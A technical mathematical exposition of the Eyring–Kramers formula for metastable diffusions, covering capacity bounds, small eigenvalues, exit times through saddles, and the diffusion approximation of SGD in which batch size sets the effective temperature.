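Most of the gap comes from the terms that the parabolas leave out. At the top, F(z) = −z²/2 + z⁴/4. Under the Gaussian weight, z has variance ε, so the quartic term multiplies the integral by about 1 + E[z⁴]/(4ε) = 1 + 3ε/4. At the minimum, with y = 1 + h, the loss is −1/4 + h² + h³ + h⁴/4, and h has variance ε/2. The cubic term adds 15ε/16 to the factor and the quartic term subtracts 3ε/16, so this integral is also multiplied by about 1 + 3ε/4. The product of the two factors is 1 + 3ε/2 to first order in ε. At ε = 0.025 the corrected value is 101,500, within one per cent of the exact time.

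Systems other than the double well behave similarly. *Thermal activation at moderate-to-high and high damping* (2012) compares Kramers' rate with exact rates for strongly damped particles and finds errors below 10 per cent once the barrier exceeds five times the temperature. *Plateau Gaps of Poisson Correctors Encode Metastable Reaction Rates* (2026) computes the rate for a quartic double well from a function that is nearly flat in each well and climbs steeply at the barrier. The escape rate is the inverse of the height difference between the two flat parts, and it converges to Kramers' value as the barrier grows.

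### Many dimensions: mass divided by capacity

In more than one dimension, the equation for w is a partial differential equation and in general has no explicit solution. Bovier and colleagues avoided solving it and instead wrote the mean transition time as a ratio. The numerator is the weight of the starting well under the stationary density, and the denominator, called the capacity, measures how easily the process crosses the pass. Similarly, the average time water spends in a tank with steady flow is the tank's volume divided by the outflow.

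Let A be a small ball around x* and B a small ball around y*. Write h(x) for the probability that the process started at x reaches A before B. This function equals 1 on A and 0 on B, and between them it satisfies Lh = 0, where

Lu = εΔu − ∇F·∇u

is the generator of the process and Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u. Applied to a function, the generator gives its average rate of change along the process. The capacity is

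cap(A, B) = ε ∫ |∇h|² e^(−F/ε) dx.

In the electrical picture, A and B are conductors held at voltages 1 and 0, and h is the voltage in between. The integral is an energy, and h minimizes it among all functions that equal 1 on A and 0 on B.

To get from the capacity to the mean time, let w(x) be the mean time to reach B, so that Lw = −1 outside B. Because the process is reversible, integration by parts gives

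∫ h (Lw) e^(−F/ε) dx = ∫ w (Lh) e^(−F/ε) dx.

The left-hand side is −∫ h e^(−F/ε) dx. On the right, Lh vanishes everywhere except on the surface of A, where h has a crease. The total weight there is −cap(A, B), the analogue of the charge on the conductor. If w is nearly constant on A, the right-hand side is close to −w(x*) cap(A, B), and therefore

E[τ] ≈ ∫ h e^(−F/ε) dx / cap(A, B).

Bovier and colleagues take a ball of radius ε and use standard inequalities for elliptic equations to show that w hardly varies over it.

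The numerator needs only a rough knowledge of h. In the starting well h is exponentially close to 1, and the Gaussian integral at the minimum gives

∫ h e^(−F/ε) dx ≈ (2πε)^(d/2) / √(det ∇²F(x*)) · e^(−F(x*)/ε).

The formula contains nothing about the destination, the well around y*, because h is small enough there to offset the factor e^(−F/ε), which is enormous if that well is much deeper. At a point y of the well, h is at most about ε^(−1/2) exp(−[F(z*) − F(y)]/ε), so the product h e^(−F/ε) is at most about ε^(−1/2) e^(−F(z*)/ε), whatever the depth.

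### Two bounds that meet at the saddle

Since the capacity is a minimum, the energy of any admissible function is an upper bound. Choose coordinates with the saddle at the origin, z₁ along the unstable direction and z₂, …, z_d along the others. Near the saddle,

F(z) ≈ F(z*) − ½|λ₁|z₁² + ½(λ₂z₂² + … + λ_d z_d²).

Bovier and colleagues take a function f that depends only on z₁ and solves the one-dimensional problem. It falls from 1 to 0 across the saddle, with slope

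f′(z₁) ≈ −√(|λ₁|/(2πε)) exp(−|λ₁|z₁²/(2ε)),

so nearly all of the fall happens within a few multiples of √(ε/|λ₁|). In the energy, f′² contributes exp(−|λ₁|z₁²/ε) and the weight e^(−F/ε) contributes exp(+|λ₁|z₁²/(2ε)), which leaves a Gaussian in z₁. The other directions give Gaussians too. Multiplying them together gives

cap(A, B) ≤ (|λ₁|/2π) · (2πε)^(d/2) / √|det ∇²F(z*)| · e^(−F(z*)/ε) · (1 + small error).

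For the lower bound, Bovier and colleagues discard parts of the true energy. They keep only a small box around the saddle, and within it only the derivative of h along z₁. The box then splits into lines parallel to the unstable direction. On each line, a function that falls from 1 to 0 has an energy of at least

ε / ∫ e^(F/ε) dz₁,

in the same way that resistances in series add up along a wire. For the line through (z₂, …, z_d) this is about

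√(ε|λ₁|/(2π)) · exp(−F(z*)/ε − (λ₂z₂² + … + λ_d z_d²)/(2ε)).

Integrating over the lines, which act like wires in parallel, gives the leading term of the upper bound. The true h is only approximately 1 and 0 at the ends of the box, but a cruder estimate of the capacity, proved first, shows that the error is negligible.

The size of the box determines the error. Its sides are of order δ = K√(ε|ln ε|), with the constant K large enough that the Gaussians are almost zero at the edge. Inside the box, the cubic terms of F, which the quadratic approximation ignores, are at most of order δ³, so they change the exponent by at most order δ³/ε, which is √ε |ln ε|^(3/2) up to a constant.

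Dividing the mass by the capacity gives the Eyring–Kramers formula. The factors (2πε)^(d/2) cancel, so the prefactor does not depend on ε. They cancel only if the potential is quadratic near both the minimum and the saddle. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) finds that a power of ε remains, sometimes with a logarithm, when the well is degenerate, meaning flatter than a quadratic in some direction.

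### What each curvature does

Writing out the determinants separates the curvatures:

prefactor = 2π √( λ₂(z*) ⋯ λ_d(z*) / ( |λ₁(z*)| λ₁(x*) ⋯ λ_d(x*) ) ).

Small curvatures at the minimum lengthen the wait because a wide well holds more of the probability, so the process spends more of its time far from the exit. Large positive curvatures at the saddle also lengthen it because they make the pass narrow, so many paths that reach the height of the saddle miss the pass.

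A flat unstable direction also slows escape. If |λ₁| falls to a quarter of its value, the region over which h drops from 1 to 0 becomes twice as wide, so the slope of h is half as steep. The squared slope is then a quarter as large over twice the width, which halves the capacity and doubles the waiting time. The drift is weak on a flat top, so the process wanders back and forth for longer and has more chances to fall back.

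A two-parameter version of the double well isolates the width of the pass. Take

F(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + ½ c(x) y², with c(x) = (k + x²)/(1 + kx²),

where k is a positive constant. Since c(±1) = 1 and c(0) = k, the curvatures are 2 and 1 at both minima for every k, and −1 and k at the saddle. The barrier is still 1/4. Only the curvature across the pass changes, and the prefactor is 4.44√k. At ε = 0.025 the formula gives these times:

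| Curvature across the pass, k | Typical width of the pass, √(ε/k) | Prefactor | Mean transition time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 24,500 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 4.44 | 97,900 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 17.8 | 391,000 |

For k = 1 the second parameter has no effect, because the curvature in its direction is the same at the minimum and the saddle and cancels. A narrower pass acts like a higher one, since multiplying the time by √k is the same as adding (ε/2) ln k to the barrier. For k = 16 this adds 0.035, or 14 per cent of ΔF. The added height goes to zero with the temperature, so it does not appear in the quasi-potential.

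The ratio of determinants comes from the stationary density, while |λ₁(z*)| in the factor 2π/|λ₁(z*)| is the rate at which the noiseless process moves away from the saddle. A change in the dynamics can therefore alter this factor without altering the determinants, provided the stationary density of the parameters stays the same. For Wang and Zhu's third-order Langevin process, which adds a velocity and a further auxiliary variable, the formula has the same determinants and exponential, but a root of a cubic equation replaces |λ₁(z*)|. Lee and Seo (2020), in *Non-reversible metastable diffusions with Gibbs invariant measure I*, add a circulating drift that leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged, and they prove that it shortens the mean transition time.

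For a general drift, the formula in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* uses the quasi-potential in place of the loss. It also contains an extra factor given by an integral along the most likely escape path, so the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle are no longer enough to determine the constant.

### Two proofs and the small eigenvalues

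Bovier and colleagues stated their 2004 theorem with a relative error of order √ε |ln ε|. Their estimate of the capacity has an error of order √ε |ln ε|^(3/2), and Berglund quotes the theorem with that error. Both bounds are loose for smooth losses. In the double well, the actual error is close to 3ε/2, which is much smaller than √ε when ε is small. The method needs only three derivatives of F, but it does not easily give further terms of an expansion in ε.

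Bernard Helffer, Markus Klein and Francis Nier obtained those terms in 2004 for infinitely differentiable losses, by studying the eigenvalues of the generator rather than the mean time. For a function g, the expected value of g(X) at time t approaches its long-run average through a sum of terms that decay like e^(−λt), where the rates λ are the eigenvalues of −L. One eigenvalue is zero and corresponds to the stationary state. If F has n minima, another n − 1 eigenvalues are exponentially small and describe the slow exchange of probability between wells, while the rest stay above a positive constant.

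Nier (2004), in *Quantitative analysis of metastability in reversible diffusion processes*, gives a simplified version of the result. In the notation used here, each small eigenvalue other than zero has the form

λ = (|λ₁(z*)|/2π) √( det ∇²F(x*) / |det ∇²F(z*)| ) e^(−ΔF/ε) (1 + c₁ε + c₂ε² + …),

where x* is one of the minima and z* is the saddle that the proof pairs with it. The leading term is the inverse of the Eyring–Kramers time. The assumptions require the barriers to differ, so that the eigenvalues have different exponential sizes.

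Earlier attempts had treated L as the energy operator of a quantum particle. A change of variables turns −L into −εΔ plus the potential |∇F|²/(4ε) − ½ΔF, where ΔF, here only, means the sum of second derivatives of F. For small ε the first term of the potential dominates, and it vanishes at every stationary point, including saddles. In the double well, the potential therefore has three wells, at −1, 0 and 1, although the process settles in only two of them. The usual approximation fails because of the middle well, since it uses a single expansion for the whole space.

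Helffer, Klein and Nier used the saddles instead. They related the operator on functions to a companion operator on vector fields, the Witten Laplacian on 1-forms, whose low-energy states concentrate at saddles of index one. Each small eigenvalue is then close to the square of an overlap between the gradient of a function that fills a well and a vector field concentrated at a saddle. These overlaps are singular values of a matrix. A small relative error in the approximate states causes only a small relative error in every singular value, even when the values differ by exponentially large factors. With ordinary eigenvalue estimates, the errors in the largest eigenvalues would be bigger than the smallest eigenvalues.

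Bovier, Gayrard and Klein (2005), in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II*, connected the eigenvalues with the waiting times. They order the minima from the deepest valley to the shallowest and consider the mean time to get from each minimum to any earlier one in the order. The corresponding small eigenvalue is the inverse of this mean time, up to a relative error of order e^(−δ/ε) for some δ > 0. Because this error is smaller than any power of ε, the expansion of Helffer, Klein and Nier also gives the mean transition time to every order in ε when both sets of assumptions hold. The 2005 paper also proves Day's exponential law for the whole passage over the saddle, not just for exits from a region inside one basin.

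The symmetric double well falls outside these eigenvalue theorems because its two valleys are equally deep. In a two-state model where the process leaves the left well at rate r₁ and the right well at rate r₂, the occupation probabilities approach their long-run values at rate r₁ + r₂. When the wells have different depths, the rate out of the deeper one is exponentially smaller, so the sum is essentially the rate out of the shallower one. When the depths are equal, both rates contribute to the sum. Michel (2017) proved the general version in *About small eigenvalues of Witten Laplacian*, where the eigenvalues come from a graph with the minima as vertices and the saddles as edges. For the symmetric double well, the eigenvalue is twice the single-well rate, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 0.025. The difference between the probabilities of the two sides therefore shrinks by a factor of e in about 51,000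 units of time, half the mean waiting time.

The smallest non-zero eigenvalue, or spectral gap, can also be defined without reference to paths, as the best constant in the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function under the stationary density by its average squared gradient. Menz and Schlichting (2012), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, used this definition to give another proof of the formula for the gap. They split the variance into the variances inside the wells and the squared differences between the wells' averages. The first part is small because the process equilibrates quickly inside a well, and the second gives the Eyring–Kramers constant. The same method gives the constant in the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which controls how fast the relative entropy to the stationary density decays. For two wells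 of equal depth the Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev constants agree to leading order, but for wells of different depths they differ by a factor of order 1/ε.

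## What it means for a region to contain one saddle

The Eyring–Kramers formula gives a transition time, which is the time the process takes to come close to another minimum. In many applications, the relevant quantity is instead an exit time, the time at which the process first leaves some region around its starting minimum x*. If the way out leads over a saddle z*, the exit time can equal the transition time, be half as long or be exponentially shorter. Which of these holds depends on where the region's boundary lies relative to z*, which the phrase "a region with one saddle" does not specify.

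### Where the boundary lies

The exact double integral for one dimension shows what moving the boundary does. A boundary at b changes only the outer integral, ∫ e^(F(z)/ε) dz up to b. Nearly all of that integral comes from a peak at the saddle, whose width is about √(ε/|λ₁|), where λ₁ is the negative curvature there. A boundary well beyond z* takes in the whole peak, a boundary at z* takes in half of it, and a boundary well short of z* takes in only a tail. For the double well at ε = 0.025, the peak has a width of 0.16, and the leading-order formulas give these times for a start at −1:

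| Boundary b | Position relative to the saddle at 0 | Mean exit time | Share of the transition time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | well beyond | 97,900 | 1 |
| 0.16 | one width beyond | 82,300 | 0.84 |
| 0 | through the saddle | 48,900 | 0.50 |
| −0.16 | one width short | 15,500 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | well short | 207 | 0.002 |

Once the boundary is a few widths beyond the saddle, its exact position hardly affects the exit time, because the process slides down the far side very quickly compared with the time it takes to cross the saddle. In many dimensions, Wang and Zhu prove that the constant is the same for any fixed closed neighbourhood of the other minimum that lies inside its well. But the region must not contain the second minimum, or the process would have to climb out of a second well before leaving.

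### Why a boundary through the saddle halves the time

Let T be the mean transition time and M the mean time to first reach the dividing surface between the two basins. The process nearly always reaches this surface close to the saddle. There the loss falls away equally on both sides, to leading order, so the process has an even chance of going on to the other minimum or falling back to x*. Going on takes a negligible time, while falling back means starting again, with a mean remaining time of T. Therefore

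T ≈ M + ½T, which gives M ≈ ½T.

The same argument gives a mean time of ½T for a process that starts on the saddle. In the double well at ε = 0.025, the exact mean times from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 are both about 51,000.

Lelièvre, Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2022), in *Eyring-Kramers exit rates for the overdamped Langevin dynamics*, prove the result for a region that is essentially a whole basin. They allow small changes near the corners of the basin, where its boundary may not be smooth, because the loss there is typically high and the process rarely visits. The process starts from the quasi-stationary distribution, the one it settles into if it stays in the region for a long time. From this start the exit time is exactly exponential and independent of the exit point. With their noise term √h dB rewritten using h = 2ε, the exit rate over a single lowest saddle is

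(|λ₁|/π) √( det ∇²F(x*) / |det ∇²F(z*)| ) e^(−ΔF/ε).

The inverse of the Eyring–Kramers time has 2π in place of π, so the theorem confirms the factor of two. Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2019), in *Small eigenvalues of the Witten Laplacian with Dirichlet boundary conditions*, find the same doubling in the smallest eigenvalue. A saddle on the boundary also raises the formula's relative error from order ε to order √ε, because the cubic term of the loss averages out to leading order over the whole peak but not over half of it.

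Papers do not always specify whether their rate is for leaving the region or for moving to the neighbouring basin. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018), a survey of exits from a region, has the constant with 2π in the denominator for a basin with the saddle on its boundary. That constant gives the rate of transitions to the neighbouring basin, which is half the exit rate that Lelièvre, Le Peutrec and Nectoux, who wrote the survey, proved in 2022.

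A single formula joins the middle rows of the table. Blassel, Lelièvre and Stoltz (2025), in *Quantitative low-temperature spectral asymptotics for reversible diffusions in temperature-dependent domains*, take a boundary that is nearly flat around the saddle and perpendicular to the unstable direction. It lies at a distance a beyond the saddle, or short of it if a is negative, and a shrinks in proportion to √ε. The result is

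mean exit time ≈ Φ( a√(|λ₁|/ε) ) × T,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A shift from one width short of the saddle to one width beyond it multiplies the exit time by about five. Blassel and colleagues wanted the formula for molecular simulations, where the user chooses the regions and a long stay in each one makes the method efficient. The basin is a common choice, but moving its boundary a few widths outwards nearly doubles the mean stay.

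### A boundary short of the saddle

If the boundary stops at a fixed distance short of the saddle, the process never has to reach the top, and the exponent changes. Nectoux (2017), in *Sharp estimate of the mean exit time of a bounded domain*, assumes that x* is the only stationary point in the region and that the loss increases outwards everywhere on the boundary. Let z be the lowest boundary point, g the outward slope of the loss there, and G the matrix of second derivatives of the loss along the boundary. If z is unique and G has only positive eigenvalues, then

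E[τ] ≈ (√(2πε)/g) √( det G / det ∇²F(x*) ) exp( [F(z) − F(x*)]/ε ).

The height of z replaces the height of the saddle in the formula, and the prefactor now contains a factor of √ε. At a saddle, the process must cross a layer about √ε wide before it is unlikely to fall back. Where the slope is g, the loss changes by ε over a distance of ε/g, so the layer is thinner by a factor of order √ε.

If the loss is constant along the boundary, the power of ε changes again, to ε^(d/2) in Nectoux's formula, because the process can leave anywhere. For the two-parameter loss F(x) = |x|²/2 and a disc of radius r, the mean exit time is about (ε/r²) e^(r²/(2ε)).

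In the double well, the boundary at −0.5 lies 0.141 above the minimum, compared with 0.25 for the saddle. Halving the temperature from 0.025 to 0.0125 multiplies the transition time by about 22,000 but the time to reach −0.5 by only about 200. The escape theorem of Hu and colleagues uses a small convex region around the minimum, so the constant in its exponent depends on that region rather than on the barrier. With unit gradient noise, for example, the exponent is 0.28/η for leaving the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 and 0.5/η for reaching the other minimum.

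### Communication height and gates

With more than one saddle in the landscape, the relevant height comes from comparing paths. The communication height between two minima is

H(x*, y*) = min over paths from x* to y* of the highest loss on the path,

and the barrier ΔF is H(x*, y*) − F(x*). Call a path lowest if it never rises above H. A gate is a set of points at height H that every lowest path must meet, with no point to spare: leaving out any one of them would let some lowest path through.

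If two saddles of equal height lie side by side, the gate consists of both, because a path can avoid either one by using the other. If they lie one behind the other, every lowest path crosses both, and each saddle is a gate by itself. Compared with a single saddle, two identical saddles side by side halve the mean waiting time, while two in a row with a shallow well between them double it, because the process falls back from the middle well half the time.

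Wang and Zhu require a single gate consisting of one saddle. They prove that this holds exactly when every lowest path goes through that saddle and at least one of them reaches the height H only there. Other saddles may exist, even at the same height, if they lead to dead ends, so counting the saddles in a region is a poor way to tell whether the one-saddle formula applies.

### Several ways out

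Suppose several saddles z₁, z₂, … lead directly out of the same well. Each has its own transition rate kᵢ, the inverse of the Eyring–Kramers time for that saddle.

In their 2018 survey, Lelièvre and colleagues describe the exit as a race between independent alarm clocks, one for each saddle, with exponential waiting times. The first clock to ring determines when the process leaves and over which saddle. The rates therefore add, so the mean transition time is 1/(k₁ + k₂ + …), and the process leaves over saddle i with probability kᵢ/(k₁ + k₂ + …). Using exit rates instead of transition rates doubles every kᵢ but doesn't change these probabilities.

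For saddles of equal height, the 2022 theorem proves these probabilities, which the quasi-potential alone cannot provide. The share of each saddle is proportional to |λ₁(zᵢ)|/√|det ∇²F(zᵢ)|. Take two passes at height 1/4 that differ only in their curvature across the pass, 1 for one and 16 for the other. At ε = 0.025 they have mean times of 97,900 and 391,000 separately and 78,300 together, and four exits in five use the wider pass. (Nectoux's paper contains a slip here: its formula for several lowest boundary points adds the times, which would mean that an extra exit prolongs the wait. The eigenvalue formula printed just below it correctly adds the rates.)

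If the saddles have different heights, nearly all transitions cross the lowest one as ε → 0, because the share crossing a higher saddle shrinks exponentially. At a fixed temperature, a higher saddle can still account for many of the transitions if it is wide enough. For example, if one of two saddles is 0.05 higher but has a sixteenth of the curvature across it, its prefactor in the rate is four times as large. About 60 per cent of transitions then cross the higher saddle at ε = 0.05, 35 per cent at ε = 0.025 and 7 per cent at ε = 0.0125. Lelièvre and colleagues prove the exponential formula for the higher saddles under further conditions, including that the saddle heights differ by less than the lowest barrier.

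### A rare detour that dominates the mean

The race between clocks gives the time to leave a well, but reaching a particular minimum can take far longer because of rare detours that the conditions of the Eyring–Kramers formula rule out. The table uses the earlier example of such a detour, modelled on Berglund's three-well potential, with every prefactor set to 1 for simplicity. The process starts in the middle well, and the target is the right-hand well, which is the deepest of the three here.

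| Move | Barrier | Mean wait at ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle to right | 0.2 | 3,000 |
| Middle to left | 0.3 | 160,000 |
| Left to middle | 0.6 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Let r, l and q be the rates of these three moves, in that order. The process stays in the middle well for a mean time of 1/(r + l). It then goes left with probability l/(r + l), in which case it has to wait 1/q on average to return and then starts again. The mean time m to reach the target therefore satisfies

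m = 1/(r + l) + (l/(r + l)) (1/q + m), so m = 1/r + l/(rq) = e^(0.2/ε) + e^(0.5/ε).

At ε = 0.025 the first term is 3,000 and the second is 490 million. Only 1.8 per cent of runs visit the left-hand well, but they account for almost the entire mean. As the temperature falls, fewer runs make this detour, but their share of the mean grows because the delay grows faster than the probability shrinks.

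The exponents 0.5 and 0.2 are the heights of the right-hand pass above the floors of the left-hand and middle wells, respectively. The detour therefore dominates exactly when the left-hand well is deeper than the middle one, however high the pass leading to it. The ratio of mass to capacity gives the same answer, because its numerator includes every well from which the process would return to the start before reaching the target, and the deepest of these wells has the most mass.

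Ordering the minima from deepest to shallowest, as for the small eigenvalues, avoids the problem. Here the order is right, left, middle, so for a process that starts in the middle well, the formula gives only the mean time to reach either of the other two wells, which is about 3,000.

### When the mean misleads

Even in a simple two-well problem, the mean is longer than a typical run, since the median of an exponential waiting time is 0.69 times its mean. In the three-well example, the median is about 2,100 and the mean is more than 200,000 times as long. A small set of simulations would probably not show this gap. With 20 runs, there is a 70 per cent chance that none takes the detour, and their average would then be around 3,000.

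The starting point can also split the runs into two groups. From the saddle of the double well, nearly half the runs reach 1 within a few units of time, while most of the others fall back and wait about 100,000 on average. The mean over all runs is 51,000, which is typical of neither group. *First passage time distribution in heterogeneity controlled kinetics* (2015) reports a similar pattern for particles diffusing towards a target. The most frequent arrival times come from direct paths, but a long exponential tail dominates the mean.

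*First passages in bounded domains* (2012) proposes a test that compares two independent runs using the first run's share of their total time, ω = τ₁/(τ₁ + τ₂). If ω is often close to 0 or 1, the mean is a poor estimate of how long an individual run takes. For exponential waiting times, ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Runs that start at the saddle clearly fail the test, because about half of all pairs combine a short run with a very long one. The three-well example would nearly pass, because both runs go straight to the target in 96 per cent of pairs.

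Wang and Zhu point out that a mean transition time does not by itself give the probability of a transition within a training run of fixed length. In the three-well example, about 95 per cent of runs reach the target within 10,000 units of time. If the transition times followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, 0.002 per cent would.

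## From stochastic gradient descent to a diffusion with an escape time

The escape times derived so far are for the Langevin equation, in which the process moves continuously under normally distributed noise. SGD moves in separate steps, and its noise comes from the choice of training examples. In *Batch Size Matters* (2017), Li, Li and colleagues set out to connect the two and so explain a finding by Nitish Keskar and colleagues that training with large batches tends to end in sharper minima and give worse results on new data. A revised version, with Wenqing Hu as first author, appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Sciences and Applications* in March 2019.

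### Matching one step

The comparison of variances that gave ε = η/2 for unit noise extends to gradient noise with any covariance matrix Σ(x). Let x_k be the position of SGD after k steps, each with an independent random draw of data. From a point x, one step has mean −η∇F(x) and covariance η²Σ(x). Compare this with the diffusion

dX = −∇F(X) ds + √η S(X) dB, with S = Σ^(1/2).

In time η, the diffusion moves by about −η∇F on average, with covariance η · ηS² = η²Σ, so the mean and covariance of its displacement agree with those of one SGD step.

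The equation contains no other information about SGD's noise. A gradient error of +1 or −1, each with probability one half, leads to the same diffusion as a normally distributed error with variance 1. Treating them alike is reasonable for ordinary fluctuations, because one unit of time contains 1/η steps and the central limit theorem makes the sum of their errors nearly normal. But an escape depends on a very unusual run of errors, which the central limit theorem does not cover.

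### Weak approximation

SGD and the diffusion use different sources of randomness, so comparing them path by path makes little sense. Weak approximation compares averages instead. The diffusion approximates SGD weakly to order p on the time interval [0, T] if, for every smooth test function g with bounded derivatives,

|E g(x_k) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη^p for all k ≤ T/η.

The constant C may depend on g and T but not on η. Hu and colleagues prove that the equation above has order 1, and that a small correction to the drift raises the order to 2.

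A Taylor expansion shows where the correction comes from. After one step of SGD from x, the average of g is

g − η∇F·∇g + ½η²[∇F·(∇²g ∇F) + tr(Σ∇²g)] + terms of order η³.

The diffusion gives the same terms after time η, plus ½η²(∇²F ∇F)·∇g. The extra term appears because the diffusion keeps adjusting to the slope as it moves, whereas SGD uses the slope at the start of the step throughout. Since ∇²F ∇F is half the gradient of |∇F|², replacing F in the drift by

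F + ¼η|∇F|²

cancels it. Without the correction, each step contributes an error of order η², and T/η steps add up to an error of order η. With the correction, the corresponding orders are η³ and η².

The correction does not change any barrier, because |∇F|² is zero at both the minimum and the saddle. It changes a curvature λ at a stationary point only slightly, to λ + ½ηλ². *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2019) develops the general theory of such approximations, which also covers SGD with momentum and Nesterov's accelerated method.

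### Batch size sets the temperature

In practice, the loss is an average over M training examples, F = (1/M)Σᵢ fᵢ, and each step averages the gradients of a random batch of m of them. Let aᵢ = ∇fᵢ − ∇F be the deviation of one example's gradient from the mean, and let V be the average of aᵢaᵢᵀ over all examples. If SGD draws the batch without replacement, two different members have a slightly negative covariance, −V/(M − 1), because the deviations add up to zero over the whole data set. The covariance of the batch average is therefore

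(1/m²)[mV − m(m − 1)V/(M − 1)] = (1/m − 1/M)Σ₀, where Σ₀ = MV/(M − 1).

Σ₀ is the usual sample covariance of the individual gradients. The noise vanishes when the batch is the whole data set. For small batches it is close to Σ₀/m, the value for sampling with replacement. (The derivation concerns a single step. Many training programs shuffle the data and work through it once per epoch, so their successive batches are not independent, as the diffusion approximation assumes.)

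Suppose now that the noise is isotropic, with Σ₀ = σ₀²I. Matching √η S dB to √(2ε) dB gives

ε = (ησ₀²/2)(1/m − 1/M) ≈ ησ₀²/(2m),

and the exponent of the escape time is

ΔF/ε ≈ 2mΔF/(ησ₀²).

Doubling the batch size or halving the step size doubles this exponent and so squares the exponential factor. The table shows the result for the double well, using the Eyring–Kramers formula with σ₀² = 32 and a very large data set, so that a batch of 32 has unit noise.

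| Batch m | Step size η | Temperature ε | Mean transition time | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 659 | 13,000 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 97,900 | 2.0 million |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 2.16 × 10⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 97,900 | 980,000 |

In the last row, the step size and the batch are both doubled, so the temperature is the same as for a batch of 32. SGD processes the same number of examples before it crosses, but in half as many steps. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) also applies the Eyring–Kramers formula to SGD with isotropic noise, and there too a larger batch lengthens the escape time through the exponential factor.

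When the batch is a large fraction of the data set, the term 1/M matters. At m = M/2 the noise variance is half of σ₀²/m, so the exponent is twice what the approximate formula gives.

### The theorem on leaving a minimum

Hu and colleagues apply the Freidlin–Wentzell exit theorem to this diffusion near a minimum x*. They assume omnidirectional noise, meaning that its variance is bounded away from zero in every direction. For any sufficiently small ball around x*, and any convex open region D inside it that contains x*, the exit time τ from D then satisfies

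η log E[τ] → Ū as η → 0,

where Ū is again the lowest quasi-potential on the boundary. Counting steps instead of time gives the same limit. It divides E[τ] by η, which adds only η log(1/η) to the left-hand side.

The ball is small enough to contain no saddle, so Ū depends on the chosen region and not on the barrier height. For the double well with unit noise, take the interval from −1.1 to −0.9. The potential is lower at the endpoint −0.9, which gives Ū = 0.018. At η = 0.05 the exponent Ū/η is only 0.36, so leaving this interval is not a rare event. An exit time that is exponential in 1/η can therefore still be short if the region is small.

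### The temperature in the one-saddle formula

In a remark after this theorem in the preprint, Hu and colleagues put ε = √η into the Eyring–Kramers formula. They probably confused the noise amplitude, which is √η for unit noise, with the temperature, which is half the square of the amplitude.

The remark contradicts the theorem. If ε were √η, the logarithm of the escape time would be close to ΔF/√η, so η log E[τ] would be close to √η ΔF, which tends to zero, whereas the theorem gives a positive limit. The table compares both readings for the double well, where the limit should be 2ΔF = 0.5.

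| η | Time with ε = √η | η log(time) | Time with ε = η/2 | η log(time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 0.41 | 54 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.23 | 659 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.13 | 97,900 | 0.57 |
| 0.025 | 22 | 0.08 | 2.16 × 10⁹ | 0.54 |

At η = 0.05, the two readings differ by a factor of about 7,000. With ε = √η, the barrier is barely higher than the temperature, so the formula would not be accurate.

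A calculation in *Batch Size Matters* also leads to this correction. Li and colleagues find that the average loss near a minimum settles (η/4) tr Σ above its minimum value, or η/4 per parameter for unit noise. For the Langevin equation at temperature ε, a parameter with curvature λ has variance ε/λ, so its average excess loss is ½λ · ε/λ = ε/2. The two excess losses agree if ε = η/2.

One can also check this directly on SGD, without the diffusion. For the loss λx²/2 with gradient noise of unit variance, each update multiplies x by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η². The long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η², so the average excess loss is η/(4 − 2ηλ). With η = 0.05 and λ = 2, the curvature at the bottom of the double well, this is 0.0132. The diffusion gives 0.0125 with ε = η/2 and 0.112 with ε = √η.

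### Escapes last longer than the proof allows

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues note that their approximation holds on [0, T] for a fixed T, but the escape time grows exponentially as η shrinks. They add that the constant in the error bound may depend on the number of parameters. In the running example with η = 0.05, a horizon of T = 10 covers only 200 steps, while an escape takes about 2 million steps.

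Extending T would not be enough, because weak approximation bounds the absolute error of an average. The probability that the diffusion crosses the double well's barrier within 10 units of time is about 10/97,900, or 0.0001, while an error of η² is 0.0025, about 25 times larger. SGD could cross ten times as often as the diffusion, or never, and the averages would still agree to this accuracy. Making η smaller does not help, because the crossing probability falls faster than any power of η.

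Only the second-order approximation requires the right noise covariance. Hu and colleagues note that at first order S can be any smooth bounded function, and Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, make the same point for any smooth positive definite covariance. Doubling the noise variance changes the averages over a fixed time by an amount of order η, which the error bound allows, but it halves the exponent of the escape time. With S = 0, the diffusion becomes gradient flow, which is still a first-order approximation of SGD but never escapes.

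The theorem on leaving a minimum is therefore a theorem about the diffusion. Applying it to SGD is an extrapolation, although a natural one.

### Approximations that hold for all time

Later papers remove the fixed horizon under conditions that keep SGD near one minimum. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*, obtain an error of order η² for all k. They do not use the diffusion's own averages, but the first two terms of their expansion in powers of η. These terms depend only on the loss and the noise near the minimum, while the diffusion can wander anywhere. Their conditions are:

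- In a ball of radius R₁ around the minimum, the loss of every possible batch is strongly convex, with curvature at least γ.
- At the minimum, no batch gradient is longer than b, and R₁ > 16b/(3γ).

Under these conditions, SGD with a small enough step size never leaves the ball. For the double well with gradient errors of fixed size, the second condition limits that size to about 0.035.

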